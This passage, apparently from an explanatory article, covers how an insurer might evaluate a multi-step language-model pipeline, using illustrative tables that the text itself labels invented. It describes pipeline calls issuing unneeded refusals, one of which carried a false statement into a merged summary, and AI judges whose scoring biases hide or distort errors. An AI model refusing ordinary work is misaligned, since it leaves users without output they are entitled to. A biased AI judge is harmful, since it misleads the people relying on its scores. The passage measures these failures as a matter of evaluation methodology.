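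For refusals, the insurer counts the runs that contain at least one unneeded refusal and how many of those refusals the program noticed. For decisions, it compares each report's outcome under the two versions and records whether a change made it right or wrong. The invented results might look like this:

| Version | Hedges kept | Runs with an unneeded refusal | Right when it should proceed | Right when it should stop |
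|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pipeline | 48% | 18 of 120 | 51 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Call 49 told to keep hedges | 80% | 18 of 120 | 48 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Program stops on a refusal | 48% | 18 of 120 | 45 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

Stopping on a refusal leaves the total at 81 right outcomes, but it may still be worthwhile. It sends six more sound cases to a person, who can write the missing summary, and it prevents six wrong recommendations.

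Keeping the hedges raises the total from 81 to 90, but that gain depends on half of the test cases being ones that should stop, and the real share may be far lower. If it were 5%, the share of right outcomes would fall from about 83% to 80%, because the new version does slightly worse on the cases that should proceed. The new version would do better only if more than 20% of cases should stop, or if a mistake on those cases cost the insurer more than a mistake on the others. At a share of 5%, it would have to cost nearly five times as much.

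#### Separating an effect from chance

Suppose the hedge instruction corrected 15 wrong outcomes and made 6 right ones wrong. Some of those 21 changes among 120 reports would have happened without the instruction. In one of Gurram's comparisons, two identical runs with random word choice switched off received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. At that rate, simply rerunning the insurer's current pipeline would change about 18 outcomes.

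The insurer can therefore learn little from the number of changed decisions unless it also runs the current pipeline twice and compares the results. The direction of the changes is more informative. If the instruction had no effect, improvements and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8% of the time. The insurer would need more reports before it could be confident that the instruction helped.

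#### Replacing one step at a time

Matched versions show whether a change helps on average. To find out why a particular run failed, the insurer can replace the output of one step and rerun only the steps after it. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if replacing it turns a failed run into a successful one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test in which a program resets the environment to its exact state before the chosen step, substitutes one action and lets the agent continue. The program repeats this several times because a single success could be luck.

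Rerunning the later steps also gives them another chance to get things right. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a rule for dealing with this confound. The insurer could deal with it by rerunning the same calls with the original handoff as a control. Suppose a run declined cover because of corrosion that nobody had confirmed, and the insurer made ten reruns of each kind. These results are also invented:

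| Handoff replaced | Calls rerun | Right with original handoff | Right with corrected handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph from call 22 | 49 and 50 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Merged summary from call 49 | 50 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A better paragraph from call 22 hardly helps, but a better merged summary nearly always does, so the merge is the likely source.

Some failures depend on more than one step. Correcting either call 31's refusal or the program that pasted it into the merge would have prevented the false statement about gas storage. *Causal Agent Replay* divides responsibility among interacting steps using Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every possible order of correcting the steps. Here, the call and the program would each receive half the responsibility. That split describes the failure fairly, but it doesn't settle which one to fix. Changing the program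 is probably easier, and it would also catch refusals from the other 47 summaries.

### What the tests cost

Running the full pipeline three times on 120 reports takes 18,000 calls for each version. The hedge instruction affects only calls 49 and 50, so the insurer can reuse the 48 paragraphs from the saved handoffs and rerun only those two calls in each run, or 720 in total. Reuse also makes the comparison more precise, because both versions merge the same paragraphs.

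A change to the summarizing calls saves much less, since the merge and the recommendation depend on all of them. Testing for interactions between calls takes even more work. A pipeline with 50 calls has 1,225 pairs, so the insurer would have to test only the pairs it suspects of interacting. The sensitivity matrix could help it choose them, but Nilayam and Nayak note that the matrix describes the pipeline only as it currently runs. The insurer would have to measure it again after a large change to a prompt, a model or a search index.

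### Judges with biases of their own

People can't read every handoff, so a developer will probably use a language model to score some of them, which can hide the effect being tested. Gurram measured a 22-point rise in errors across 1,085 pairs, using a program that checked the tool calls and compared the answer with the values the tools should have returned. On the same pairs, a panel of three AI judges found a rise of 2.5 points. The judges saw a description of the task but not the correct values, and they marked about two-thirds of the results wrong with or without the altered call.

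Human reviewers made mistakes for the same reason. In four cases, an agent correctly declined to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that didn't exist, but the reviewers marked it wrong because the description was written as if the action had taken place. The insurer's reviewers would also need to know which cases should stop.

Judges may also react to the hedges. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that models evaluating job interviews gave hedged answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. A judge with this preference could favor a pipeline for losing its hedges. Liao's AI reviewers, however, preferred the more qualified paragraphs. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the setting, so asking a judge which summary is better is risky. It's safer to ask whether a specific finding has kept its hedge.

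### Errors that compound in the evaluation

The evaluation is itself a kind of pipeline. Someone writes the test cases, a simulation may stand in for real users, and a judge scores the results. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that weaknesses at these three stages multiply:

*V*_total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Each *V* runs from 0 to 1 and represents how well one stage measures what it should. For example, if the test cases lose 30% of the valid signal, the simulation 20% and the judge 25%, the evaluation retains at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%, even though no single stage seems disastrous.

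The 42% figure depends on the three losses being independent. If each loss makes some test cases useless, as many as 70% could survive when the failures fall on the same cases, but only 25% when no case fails at more than one stage. Caban warns that the calculated limit is too optimistic when one company's models write the tests, play the users and judge the results. Estimates of each stage's quality usually come from other pipelines and leave out the biases these models share.

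The three values also measure different things: how closely the test cases match real ones, how well simulated results match real results, and how far the judge agrees with people. Their product is therefore a rough warning and can't be read as a percentage. Caban presents the formula as a conceptual limit, not a theorem. He could not calculate the product for any of the five benchmark setups he examined because none had a suitable measurement of its judging stage.

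Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance, though a few of the 55 involved no rating. The correction matters because a judge that always answers "no refusal" would agree with people 95% of the time if only 5% of runs contained a refusal.

Caban recommends using judges from at least two companies' model families. That may reduce shared bias, but a larger panel isn't always more accurate. Gurram's study measured agreement with the human majority on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini scored 0.54 alone, while a panel that added GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.41. The insurer would probably learn more if its engineers checked two samples of the judge's verdicts, one from cases that should proceed and one from cases that should stop.
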